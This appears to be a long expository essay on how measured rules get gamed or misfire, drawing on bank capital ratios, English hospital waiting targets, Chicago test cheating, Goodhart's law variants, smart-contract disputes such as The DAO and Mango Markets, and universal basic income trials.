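Haldane and Madouros compared the leverage ratios and risk-weighted ratios of about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 failed in the crisis, which means they went into resolution (an official process for winding up or restructuring a bank) or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, the failed banks' leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a statistically significant difference. The difference in risk-weighted ratios was not statistically significant.

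The ranking reversed in a second sample of 8,500 American banks, most of them small and regional, of which 442 failed. The risk-weighted ratio significantly predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. Small banks may have simpler risks, which detailed weights can capture. Or the leverage ratio may have lost its value as a warning because American banks already had to meet a minimum, which gave them a reason to hold riskier assets.

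They tried to choose between these explanations by predicting the small banks' failures from five standard indicators of a bank's health. When they fitted the model to a random sample of 100 banks, it predicted failures among other banks less accurately than any single indicator did. Even with 1,000 banks, it did worse than a single measure of liquidity. This supports the argument that simple methods do well with little data, but it doesn't rule out the second explanation, because none of these models controls for the existing leverage rule.

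Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, repeated the comparison with 116 large banks in 25 countries, 42 of which failed. For each of 11 indicators, they found the cut-off that best separated failed banks from survivors. A leverage ratio below 4.15 per cent picked out 74 per cent of the banks that failed (its hit rate) and 35 per cent of those that survived (its false-alarm rate). They scored each indicator by subtracting its hit rate from its false-alarm rate and halving the result, so a perfect indicator would score −0.5 and a useless one 0. The leverage ratio scored −0.20 and the risk-weighted ratio −0.11.

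The banks' risk-weighted ratios for 2006 still used the few broad categories of Basel I, so these results do not test the elaborate models of Basel II. Most of the banks outside the United States also had no minimum leverage ratio, so they had little reason to manage the figure. Aikman and colleagues found that the leverage ratio predicted failure less well among the American banks in their sample, which had a minimum. The studies therefore show that the leverage ratio was a good measure before most regulators made it a target.

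### The leverage ratio becomes a rule

Basel III, agreed in 2010, introduced an international minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent. Haldane and Madouros thought it was far too low, because the largest banks would have needed more than 7 per cent to guard against failure in the crisis. The usual objection to any such minimum is that it encourages banks to take risks. If a bank must hold the same capital against a government bond that pays 3 per cent and a loan that pays 7 per cent, the loan earns more on that capital.

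American regulators introduced a flat minimum capital requirement for banks in 1981. By 1987 Paul Volcker, the head of the Federal Reserve, was saying that it had encouraged some banks to cut back on safe assets. Choi, Holcomb and Morgan (2018) report in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* that the one study of the period to test this claim found no significant shift away from safe assets. They could test it better because a new American leverage rule covered only the largest banks.

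Choi and colleagues compared the 15 banks under the rule with the 18 next largest, using records of every security the banks held. Average yields at the covered banks rose by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the others. The change began in 2014, when regulators settled the details, more than three years before the rule took effect. The covered banks sold safe securities and bought riskier ones, but their loans did not become riskier. Overall, the banks were no more likely to fail than before, apparently because those closest to the limit also raised their capital. Choi and colleagues concluded that the rule reduced leverage but did not seem to have made banks safer.

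Grill and Lang reached a more favourable conclusion about Europe. Their model predicted that banks would take slightly more risk but that the extra capital would more than make up for it, and data from a large sample of EU banks supported this. Both studies found the response that the objection predicts, but neither found that it outweighed the benefit of the added capital.

In November 2025 American regulators weakened the rule anyway, with effect from April 2026. The eight largest banking groups had needed a leverage ratio of 5 per cent to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses, and the banks they own had needed 6 per cent. Under the new rule, a group needs 3 per cent plus half of a surcharge based on factors such as its size and its links to other institutions, so a group with a 2 per cent surcharge needs 4 per cent. The banks it owns never need more than 4 per cent.

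The regulators wanted the leverage ratio to be a backstop that rarely affects a bank's decisions. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025) estimates that it had been the strictest capital requirement for five of the eight groups and for eight of the nine main banks they own. The regulators worried especially that it discouraged banks from trading US government bonds, which carry little risk but require as much capital under the ratio as any other asset. Aiken, Hewko and colleagues' *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (2025), a Federal Reserve staff memo, estimates that the rule lowers required capital by $13 billion for the groups and $219 billion for their main banks. The staff expected nearly all of the $219 billion to stay within each group.

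Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, voted against the change. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, Barr (2025) argued that the largest banks had been reducing their measured risk to lower their risk-weighted requirements, and that a leverage ratio exists to prevent this. He also objected that the surcharge made a fairly simple ratio harder for investors to follow. In a statement with the same title, his colleague Miran (2025) supported the change but wanted to exclude government bonds and central bank reserves from the ratio. The regulators refused, partly to keep treating all assets alike. Miran's exception would have removed a real problem, but it would also have introduced risk weighting into the ratio.

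### Waiting for an operation in England

In 2001 the English health department began publishing a star rating for each public health care organisation. The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets, with a few key ones counting most, and managers with poor results risked public shaming and dismissal. Economists called the system "targets and terror". OHE, a health economics research organisation, reports that the maximum wait for planned hospital care fell from 18 months in 2000 to 12 months in 2003, 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008.

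Hospitals had several ways to meet a target like this without treating patients better. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes three from the Soviet Union, where factories worked to targets for some 60 years. If planners base next year's target on this year's output, managers hold output down to avoid a higher target. If everyone has the same target, those who already exceed it can let their performance slip. Managers can also neglect whatever nobody measures. The first two problems are hard to solve together, because giving each unit its own target worsens the first and giving them all the same target worsens the second.

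There is good evidence that health service targets in England were gamed. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting about 6,000 patients. A target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours led many practices to refuse bookings further ahead, as a voter told Tony Blair during the 2005 election campaign. The most serious case was at Bristol Eye Hospital, which met its target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its clinical director told a parliamentary committee that the delays had caused at least 25 patients to lose vision over two years.

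Nevertheless, waits really did fall. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares England with Scotland, which had the same kind of health service but did not adopt the target regime. It measures how the share of patients waiting more than 6, 9 and 12 months changed in each country, and subtracts the Scottish change from the English one. For example, if the English share fell from 25 to 15 per cent while the Scottish share fell from 20 to 18 per cent, this method would attribute a fall of 8 percentage points to the targets. It assumes that the two countries would have followed the same trend without the targets.

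The share of patients with long waits fell in England relative to Scotland in both the published and unpublished figures that Propper and colleagues used, though the size of the effect differed. When researchers added data on individual English hospitals, they found no apparent decline in other aspects of care. Davies, in *Targets alone will not solve the NHS backlog*, also cites good evidence that a four-hour limit on waits in emergency departments substantially reduced deaths. Deaths are particularly useful evidence because a hospital can't easily conceal them in its records.

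The Scottish comparison measures the average effect of the targets, so it does not rule out serious harm at Bristol and a few other hospitals. Bevan and Hood point out that a government looking only at reported figures cannot tell apart four situations: care has improved throughout, care has improved at the expense of something unmeasured, staff have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or someone has falsified the data. The English government could have learned which situation it faced only from information produced for some purpose other than meeting the target.

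### Cheating in Chicago's classrooms

In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils scored at the national norm in reading, and requiring pupils in some grades to reach a minimum test score to move up. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt's *Rotten Apples* (2003) examined test records from 1993 to 2000 for signs that teachers or administrators had tampered with pupils' answers.

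They looked for classes that showed two signs at once. One was a large jump in scores followed by a small gain or a fall the next year, because pupils learn nothing from answers that a teacher has filled in. The other was an odd pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers, or pupils getting hard questions right after missing easy ones. Honest classes can show either sign, since a good teacher may be followed by a poor one and pupils who studied a topic together may make the same mistakes, but they should rarely show both. If the signs were unrelated, only 0.25 per cent of classes would be in the top 5 per cent for both.

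Far more classes than that stood out on both. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that even fairly small changes in incentives affected its frequency. In 2002 the school system let them choose classes to retest under tighter supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected, while classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers mostly kept them.

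Most teachers did not cheat seriously, but the scores had other problems. In a separate 2005 study, Jacob found that results on the high-stakes test rose sharply after 1996, while younger pupils did no better on a state exam that had no consequences for them or their schools. Even without cheating, then, the high-stakes results would have overstated how much younger pupils had learned. Schools also placed more pupils in special education and shifted effort away from science and social studies.

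### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) separates four different problems covered by the law, only one of which requires anyone to behave badly.

The first is selection on noise, which they call regressional Goodhart. Any score is partly luck, so the highest scorers tend to be luckier as well as better than the rest. Suppose a city gives bonuses to the teachers whose classes make the largest gains. Teachers' real effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck, such as a flu outbreak on the day of the test, has a standard deviation of 4 points. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a teacher's real effect, measured from the average, is

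estimated effect = score × (variance of real effects) / (variance of real effects + variance of luck)

The fraction is 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36. A teacher whose class scores 10 points above average is therefore likely to be only 3.6 points better than average, and the other 6.4 points are luck. If nothing else changes, these teachers' classes will score about 3.6 points above average next year, and the city may wrongly conclude that the bonus made the teachers lazy. Averaging over four years cuts the variance of luck to 4, which raises the fraction to 9/13, so a teacher who averages 10 points above the mean is likely to be 6.9 points better. Jacob and Levitt could not rely on falling scores alone to identify cheating because scores also fall after a lucky year, but luck doesn't produce long runs of identical answers.

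A measure can also work well in ordinary conditions and fail in extreme ones. Aikman and colleagues simulated banks that estimated the risk of their corporate loans from the previous five years of defaults. After a long calm period, the estimates and the required capital fell, leaving the banks exposed when many borrowers defaulted at once. Losses exceeded capital ten times as often as regulators intended. The model met its target when it used about 20 years of data, and a simple minimum on the estimated risk also helped a great deal. Fixed weights avoided these shortfalls across a typical portfolio. They required about 50% more capital, but they still performed better when the researchers adjusted them to require the same average amount as the model.

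The third kind of failure comes from mistaking a sign of success for its cause. Haldane and Madouros found that the stock-market value of a bank's shares, divided by its total assets, was about ten times as good at explaining bank failures as the risk-weighted ratio. Share prices are informative partly because investors notice when a bank is in trouble. If a government banned investors from betting against bank shares, prices and the ratio might rise, but the banks would have no more capital to absorb losses.

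The last kind, adversarial Goodhart, is deliberate gaming by people whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the measure. They can also exploit the weaknesses behind the other kinds. A bank that knows which assets its regulator underestimates the risk of can buy those assets, so its portfolio will be riskier than a random selection with the same official risk weights. More data helps when errors are due to chance, but it may not help here, because the bank can learn from the data too.

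### Why some measures hold up better

Teachers in Chicago had access to the answer sheets that determined what happened to their schools. English hospitals kept their own waiting lists, and large banks estimated their own risk weights. An outsider can often check such figures at little expense, as the retest in Chicago showed. In 2009 the British financial regulator asked banks how much capital they would hold against the same imaginary portfolio, so any differences had to come from their models. The leverage ratio needs fewer estimates but still uses some, since American accounting rules let banks report smaller totals for some derivatives than most other countries' rules.

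Independent reporting would not have helped the patients at Bristol Eye Hospital, because the hospital really was seeing its new patients on time. It also would not stop a bank from swapping bonds for riskier loans. In both cases the reported number is true, but it can improve or stay the same while the outcome gets worse. The same problem would arise if developers gamed a limit based on perplexity, as Kaplan worries they could, or rearranged AI training to keep a compute count low.

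A shorter wait is a benefit in itself, at least to the patient who gets it, so a hospital that honestly cut its waits had achieved part of what the government wanted. Capital is similar, because it absorbs losses whatever the bank's motive for raising it. A test score, however, is only evidence of learning and can rise without any. This may be why the waiting-time and leverage rules produced some real gains despite the gaming, while the test-score gains in Chicago mostly did not appear on the younger pupils' other exam.

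A second measure helps most when gaming the first worsens the second or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the invented bank must have a leverage ratio of at least 4 per cent and a risk-weighted ratio of at least 7 per cent. It has £4 billion of capital, which is just enough, since the leverage rule requires £4 billion and the risk-weighted rule £3.85 billion. If it swaps its bonds for business loans, the risk-weighted requirement rises to £5.25 billion and it has to find another £1.25 billion. If it lowers its estimate of mortgage risk instead, the risk-weighted requirement falls to £2.45 billion, but the leverage rule still requires £4 billion. The leverage rule alone would have let the bank make the swap without more capital, and the risk-weighted rule alone would have let it reduce its capital by lowering the estimate.

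Haldane and Madouros recommended putting the two ratios on a more equal footing for this reason, although their speech is better known for defending simplicity. On a Bank of England staff blog, Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) explain that Basel III as a whole similarly uses separate requirements for separate weaknesses, as a skier packs a coat for the cold and a helmet for falls.

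Adding measures to a rule can increase false alarms, even when the measures are simple. Aikman and colleagues built a decision tree with up to four yes-or-no questions about a bank, starting with whether its leverage ratio is below 4.1 per cent. The Swiss bank UBS, with a ratio of 1.7 per cent, is flagged at the first question, although its other figures looked healthy. The American bank Wachovia passes, despite the losses it was about to suffer on risky mortgages. The tree flagged 82 per cent of the banks that failed, compared with 74 per cent for the leverage ratio alone, but it also wrongly flagged about half of the banks that survived, compared with 35 per cent. Aikman and colleagues still prefer to combine indicators, partly because banks would find it easier to get around a rule based on only one. The false alarms would do less harm if regulators used the tree only to decide which banks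 to examine more closely, not to set capital requirements.

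## Whether a rule can run without an interpreter: smart contracts

Bank supervisors can examine a bank whose ratio looks too good, and Chicago's school system could order a retest. Smart contracts are meant to run without anyone in that role, so nobody checks whether a payment makes sense before the program sends it.

### A warning that became an ideal

Supporters of this approach often say that "code is law", a phrase the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made famous in 1999 as a warning about private power. *Code Is Law* (Lessig, 2000) argues that software regulates people online, as statutes do elsewhere, and can threaten their liberty. A website for adults might accept a certificate showing only that a visitor is over 18, or demand one that also reveals a name and address. Whoever writes the certificate software decides how much privacy visitors keep, and may not protect it unless customers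 or the law give them a reason to. Lessig also mentions RealJukebox, a music program that secretly sent its maker information from users' hard disks.

Lessig concluded that keeping the government out of the internet does not end regulation, because private interests regulate it instead. *The Code Is the Law* (Lessig, 1999) asks companies to publish their code so that users can see the rules and choose between them. Lessig was not a cyberlibertarian, and Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* recalls that he insisted on the importance of politics in shaping the internet.

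Blockchain developers later adopted the phrase as an ideal. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes their version as the theory that anything people do on blockchain software is permissible if it follows the logic of the code. These developers hoped that good enough code would remove the need for the accountability that Lessig worried programmers would lack.

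### How a contract executes

On Ethereum, a smart contract has its own account, with an address, a balance and a stored program. A user starts the program by sending a signed message that names one of its functions, and pays a fee for each step of computation. Thousands of computers run that function on the same inputs and must agree on the result. If a condition fails partway through, the whole transaction is void and the user loses only the fee. Otherwise the network records the result in the shared ledger, and every later entry builds on it.

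A bank customer who pays a fraudster can ask the bank to reverse the payment, and can complain to a regulator if it refuses. A smart contract offers nothing like this unless its programmer included it, such as an administrator's key that pauses withdrawals. Without such a key, the victim has to persuade either whoever now holds the money to return it or the people who run the computers to change the ledger. A judge can order a person to pay, but the order does not change how the program runs.

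### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund with no managers. In May 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, then worth some $150 million, or about 14 per cent of all ether. Investors received tokens to vote on which projects to finance. The fund's published terms gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language. But a few people called curators, including Buterin, had to approve an address before the fund could send it money.

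The designers worried that a majority might vote to pay itself everything, so they let any investor leave with a share of the money. When an investor left, the program moved their share into a new fund, sent them any earnings due, and only then set their balance to zero. But a payment on Ethereum can go to another program, which runs as soon as the payment arrives. That program could submit another request to leave before the balance was set to zero, and the same share would be moved again. An investor with a share of 100 ether who made the request 30 times before the first one finished would move 3,000 ether.

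Computer scientists had called for a moratorium on the fund in late May because of other weaknesses, and programmers were discussing this type of flaw by early June. On 17 June somebody used it to move about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, into a new fund. Volunteers then exploited the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach. Nobody could withdraw money from a new fund for about four weeks, so Ethereum's users had time to argue about what to do.

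They debated three options. They could let the attacker keep the ether. They could ask miners, who at the time added blocks to the ledger, to reject any transaction that moved it, which would have frozen the money without rewriting any records. Or they could rewrite the balances and refund the investors. The freeze was popular until researchers found that an attacker could swamp miners with transactions that took a lot of work to check but paid no fee once rejected.

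Supporters of a refund said that this was theft, whatever the code allowed, and that a thief with more than 4 per cent of all ether would be a danger to a young network. They also saw a blockchain as an agreement that its users could change if enough of them wanted to. Opponents replied that a ledger is worth little if a popular campaign can reverse its entries, and that governments would ask for reversals next. Some also objected that prominent developers had invested in the fund or served as its curators. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker called the ether a legitimate reward under the fund's terms.

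In an informal poll weighted by holdings, about 87 per cent of the vote favoured the refund, but the voters held only around 5 per cent of all ether. The developers of the most widely used Ethereum software relied on this poll when they made the refund the default setting. On 20 July the new version moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. In this split, known as a hard fork, a minority kept running the old rules on a separate ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money.

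The institution that decided the case existed before the fork. It consisted of developers whose software most people installed, miners who chose what to run, and exchanges that decided which ledger to list as "Ethereum". Their power had been easy to overlook because nobody had asked them to overrule a contract. Defenders of the ideal can fairly point out that opponents of the fork could keep their ether and stay on the original ledger, Ethereum Classic, whereas people who lose in court have no such exit. But Ethereum Classic has an institution too, and in 2017 its users changed the rules to limit the supply of new coins.

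### A freeze that nobody reversed

Parity, a company founded by a co-founder of Ethereum, wrote wallets that required several people to approve a payment. To save on fees, hundreds of these wallets relied on one shared contract for most of their code. Parity had not given that contract an owner. In November 2017 a user calling himself devops199 made himself its owner and then triggered its self-destruct function. He said he did it by accident. The wallets still held their money but no longer had the code needed to send it.

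| | The DAO | Parity wallets |
|---|---|---|
| Ether lost or frozen | About 3.6 million | About 514,000, in 587 wallets |
| Share of all ether | More than 4% | About 0.5% |
| Who had the money | An attacker | Nobody |
| Deadline for acting | About four weeks | None |
| What users decided | Refund | No change |

The frozen ether was worth about $150 million, roughly three times as much in dollars as the attacker took from The DAO. In April 2018 a developer at Parity proposed restoring the missing code. This would have been a smaller intervention than the DAO refund, because it would only have returned control to the undisputed owners. In another poll weighted by holdings, about 55 per cent of the ether opposed the proposal and 39 per cent supported it. Parity did not force a split.

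Someone who sees immutability as a promise could take this as evidence that Ethereum had matured and stopped making exceptions. But the process also treated two groups of victims differently, with no hearing and no published criteria. That is hard to reconcile with Buterin's idea of credible neutrality, because the size of a loss and the number of people who shared it seem to have mattered a great deal. Rescues have also continued elsewhere. DL News reports that Gnosis Chain, a smaller blockchain, used a hard fork to recover $9 million lost in a hack.

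### What judges made of the code

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a lending and trading platform run by smart contracts. He traded with himself to build a large position tied to the price of Mango's token, MNGO, then bought the token on other exchanges, which raised its price more than tenfold. Mango's program valued his position at the new price and let him borrow other users' deposits against it. He called this a legal trading strategy. According to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025), he returned $67 million under a settlement reached through Mango's DAO, the token holders who governed the platform.

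A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because there was no evidence that Eisenberg had told Mango anything false. The platform had no terms of service and, in the judge's view, pressing a button labelled "borrow" was not a promise to repay. The program itself had also measured the collateral's value.

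This was a narrower victory than "code is law" would require. The judge set aside Eisenberg's two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district, and Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes that they could retry him on those charges. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that what a platform's code allows can matter because it shapes what users expect of each other. But the judge did not think it relevant to Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges.

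Prosecutors appealed in December 2025. They argued that Mango's user guide did require borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. They also argued that the program was not special, because people controlled it and had paused it after the attack. If they are right about the guide, Mango had an ordinary text alongside the code, and somebody still has to interpret that text.

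The case of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also depended on whether anyone had lied. Some trading bots on Ethereum look for large pending purchases, buy the same token first and resell it at the higher price. In April 2023 the brothers used pending purchases as bait for such bots. They also ran validators, the computers that now approve Ethereum's blocks of transactions. A go-between called a relay should keep a block's contents secret until a validator has committed to it, but the brothers used a bug in one to see the bots' orders early and rearrange the block. This left the bots with tokens they could not resell and made the brothers about $25 million in 12 seconds.

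The brothers' jury deadlocked in November 2025. A year later Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them, having found no evidence of a material misrepresentation. They had sent the relay false data, but *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the false fields did not affect how the relay behaved. Clarke said the question was not whether the brothers' conduct was "right or moral" (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). She also observed that no regulated market with rules against such trades was involved.

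Between the deadlock and the acquittal, another Manhattan jury rejected a similar defence. Jonathan Spalletta had exploited Uranium Finance, an automated exchange, twice in April 2021. The Record reports that after the first attack, Uranium agreed that he could keep $386,000 and avoid prosecution if he returned the rest. He then used a different coding error to take $53.3 million, and the exchange shut down. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged him with computer fraud and money laundering. His lawyers argued that he had done nothing malicious with the code (Law360, *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*) and that he had not "damaged" the exchange (Law360, *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears*). The jury convicted him in October 2026 after about two hours (Law360, *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance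 Heist*).

So American judges have accepted that it is hard to deceive a program that checks everything itself and comes with no other terms, but not that whatever the code permits is allowed. The difficulty of deceiving a program defeats a charge of fraud by false statement, but not necessarily one of computer fraud. Victims have also had little success suing the programmers. In March 2026 a federal court in New York dismissed another attempt to hold Uniswap Labs, the developer of the automated exchange Uniswap, responsible for fraudulent tokens that other people had sold there. The National Law Review's *Token Fraud Decision Sets Limits on Crypto Platform Liability* (2026) quotes an earlier appeal ruling in the same dispute that it "defies logic" to make a contract's drafter liable under securities law for a stranger's misuse of it.

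### What no text foresees

Economists attribute such disputes to incomplete contracts, which do not settle what should happen in every possible situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete. A contract that depended on ten yes-or-no facts would need to cover 1,024 combinations, and one that depended on thirty would need to cover more than a billion. The parties also cannot list some of the facts in advance. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that ownership matters because the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open.

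When a written contract has a gap, the parties negotiate or a judge fills it. A smart contract produces a result for every input, including inputs its author never considered, so a gap may go unnoticed until somebody profits from it. In practice, the first person to find the gap decides the outcome, as happened with The DAO.

An unforeseen situation can have the same effect without an attack. Maker is a lending system that automatically auctions a borrower's ether when the price drops too far. Its designers expected bidders to compete, but on 12 March 2020 the price of ether fell by more than a third, and the network became so congested that few bids got through. Some bidders won with bids of zero, collecting about $8 million of ether in total. Holders of Maker's voting tokens then lengthened the auctions and sold new tokens to cover the shortfall.

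Flexible contracts also have drawbacks. If a judge or administrator can reopen a bargain, one side may wait until the other has committed money and then demand better terms. A trader in Lagos is also unlikely to sue a stranger in Lima over $50. For two such people, a program that sometimes gives a perverse result may be better than a legal right they can't afford to use.

The legal scholar Laurence Diver, who has also worked as a web developer, objects to the way code enforces rules as well as to the occasional bad result. *Digisprudence* (Diver, 2022) uses the term "computational legalism" for an extreme kind of unreflective rule-following that software easily imposes on people. A driver can read a speed limit, decide that an emergency justifies breaking it, and explain this to a judge afterwards. Code often takes effect before anyone can think about what the rule means or whether it should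 apply. Companies also write code in private, without the procedures and constitutional limits that bind a legislature. Diver therefore wants code tested for legitimacy at the design stage, and wants programmers to build in choice, delay, oversight and, above all, a way to contest the result.

Diver thinks Lessig relied too much on transparency, and what happened to The DAO supports this view. Anyone could read its code, which helped the attacker as much as the critics. The investors got their money back because withdrawals required a four-week wait, the kind of delay Diver recommends.

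His remedies also create new risks, because anyone who can pause or correct a contract can misuse that power or lose control of it. In March 2022 hackers took about $620 million from Ronin, a system for moving assets between blockchains, after obtaining five of the nine keys used to approve withdrawals. Ronin's weakness was its human approvers, so adding people to a contract does not necessarily make it safer.

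### Contracts that have run for years

Some narrow automatic contracts have worked very well, which weakens Diver's critique. A contract that exchanges ether for an equal number of tokens, and back again, has run unchanged since December 2017 and has held millions of ether. The core trading contracts of Uniswap's second version have run since May 2020, and nobody can rewrite them. Uniswap had handled more than $3 trillion of trades across all its versions by 2025.

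Uniswap's second version works by one formula. Each pool holds two assets, in amounts x and y, and a trade must not reduce their product:

x × y = k

Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and 200,000 dollar tokens, so k is 20 million. If a trader adds 10 ether, the pool must keep 20,000,000/110, or about 181,818 tokens, and the trader receives the other 18,182 (ignoring the fee). The more ether people sell to the pool, the less it pays per ether, so the price adjusts without anyone setting it.

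Uranium had copied this design and changed some of the numbers. Its programmers raised a multiplier from 1,000 to 10,000 on one side of the check but left it at 1,000 on the other. The check applied the multiplier twice, so the program accepted trades that left the product at a hundredth of its proper value. In the pool above, a trader could have taken 198,000 of the 200,000 tokens for almost nothing. A simple rule is easier to check, but someone still has to check it. The two exchanges used the same rule and differed mainly in one mistake that a competent reviewer might have caught.

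Uniswap's formula needs very little interpretation because everything it uses is already on the ledger. It does not take into account a token's real worth or its seller's honesty, so it will trade a fraudulent token as readily as a sound one. Mango's program needed an outside price, which Eisenberg was able to change. The DAO was supposed to finance projects whose quality no program could measure. Limits on AI training enforced inside chips would face a similar problem if they depended on the purpose of the computation.

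Timing also matters, because a Uniswap trade finishes in one step and circumstances can't change partway through, whereas a loan can last through a crash. Uniswap's designers did expect a later decision about fees, so the second version's code let an authorised account divert a sixth of the trading fee from the people who supply the pools, but gave it no power over their deposits. In December 2025, token holders voted to turn this on. Suppliers who dislike the decision can withdraw their assets and supply them elsewhere.

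Automatic execution works less well when it affects people who never agreed to it. Tornado Cash is a set of contracts that mixes users' deposits to hide where the money came from, and The Record reports that Spalletta used it to launder what he took. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, but the contracts kept running because nobody could switch them off. In November 2024 an appeals court held that the Treasury could not treat the unchangeable contracts as property under the sanctions law, since nobody could own or control them. The code worked as its users wanted, but the people whose money it helped to hide had no way to object.

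## Whether universal payments deliver better than targeted ones

A flat payment to every adult leaves officials even less to interpret than a smart contract does. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman (2021), the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero and shift power from workers to the owners of capital. To fund a flat payment from the wealth AI creates, he proposed an American Equity Fund, which would collect 2.5 per cent of the value of large companies each year, in shares, and 2.5 per cent of the value of private land, in cash. The fund would pay every citizen over 18 once a year.

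Altman valued companies at $50 trillion and land at $30 trillion, assumed both values would double in a decade, and subtracted 15 per cent because the tax would lower them. At 2.5 per cent of the remaining $136 trillion, the fund would collect $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults.

Altman's reason was partly that he distrusted administrators. In GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), a seminar transcript, he says he does not believe in "paternalistic institutions deciding what people need". He also says that his policy predictions are "probably bad" and that the audience should pay more attention to his technological ones. He has since moved away from a fixed payment. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes him as saying in 2026 that he no longer believed in UBI "as much as I once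 did" and wanted collective ownership of computing power or shares.

In April 2026 Elon Musk called for a "Universal HIGH INCOME" paid by federal cheque (The Washington Times, 2026). He said it would not cause inflation because AI and robots would produce so many goods. Widerquist (2026), in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, calls this possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking".

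Liu's *Beyond Redistribution* accepts that a basic income could reduce inequality but objects to offering it as the answer to automation. A basic income compensates workers after they lose their jobs and leaves executives to decide which jobs to automate. Companies might even automate faster if they knew the state would support the people they dismissed. This objection also applies to targeted benefits, and is a reason to want other policies alongside payments.

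### The case for paying everyone, and the bill

Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal Basic Income* that applying for a means-tested benefit takes time and is sometimes demeaning, which puts off some of those who need the money most. In Britain, about a third of the pensioners entitled to Pension Credit, a means-tested top-up, do not claim it. When everyone receives a payment, nobody has to prove that they are poor, and taking it does not mark them as poor.

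The obvious objection to universal payments is their cost. Paying $1,000 a month to about 260 million American adults would cost $3.12 trillion a year before any offset, or about 60 per cent of what the federal government collected in 2025. But many people would return much of their payment through higher taxes. The table shows an invented country of five people, where a 20 per cent income tax funds a $12,000 payment to each person.

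| Income | Tax | Payment | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $2,000 | $12,000 | +$10,000 |
| $30,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | +$6,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 0 |
| $80,000 | $16,000 | $12,000 | −$4,000 |
| $120,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 | −$12,000 |

The government pays out $60,000, but only $16,000 of it moves from richer people to poorer ones. A universal payment still reduces the reward for work, because everyone now keeps 20 cents less of each extra dollar they earn. Hanna and Olken (2018) make this point in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, against the common claim that a UBI does not discourage work because the payment does not shrink as people earn more.

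A targeted scheme could produce the same final incomes if the government paid $10,000 to the first person and $6,000 to the second, and taxed only the last two. The schemes differ in when officials need to know people's incomes. Under a targeted scheme, they need to know before they pay, while under a universal one they can pay first and let the tax office work out the rest at the end of the year. Much of the practical argument for universality depends on how hard it is to get that information in time.

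### What the cash trials found

Most trials test whether cash helps people, not whether everyone should receive it. The 19th (2024) reported that more than 150 guaranteed-income programmes had served over 50,000 Americans since 2018, and that many of the recipients were women on low incomes.

The most thorough American trial came from OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman founded. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, while research grants paid for the design and analysis. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 randomly chosen people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month and another 2,000 received $50. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household incomes averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment equalled about 40 per cent of that average.

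Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients' income from other sources was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less, and their partners cut back by about as much. In the January 2026 revision, the payments reduced the share of participants in work by 4.1 percentage points, about twice the original estimate. The revised figure combines participants' survey answers, which suggest a fall of 2 points, with employers' reports to the state, which suggest 7.

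These are differences from the control group, and most people in both groups were earning more by the end. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that recipients' income in the third year averaged $36,278 without the payments and $48,278 with them, while the control group's averaged $38,767, including their $50 a month.

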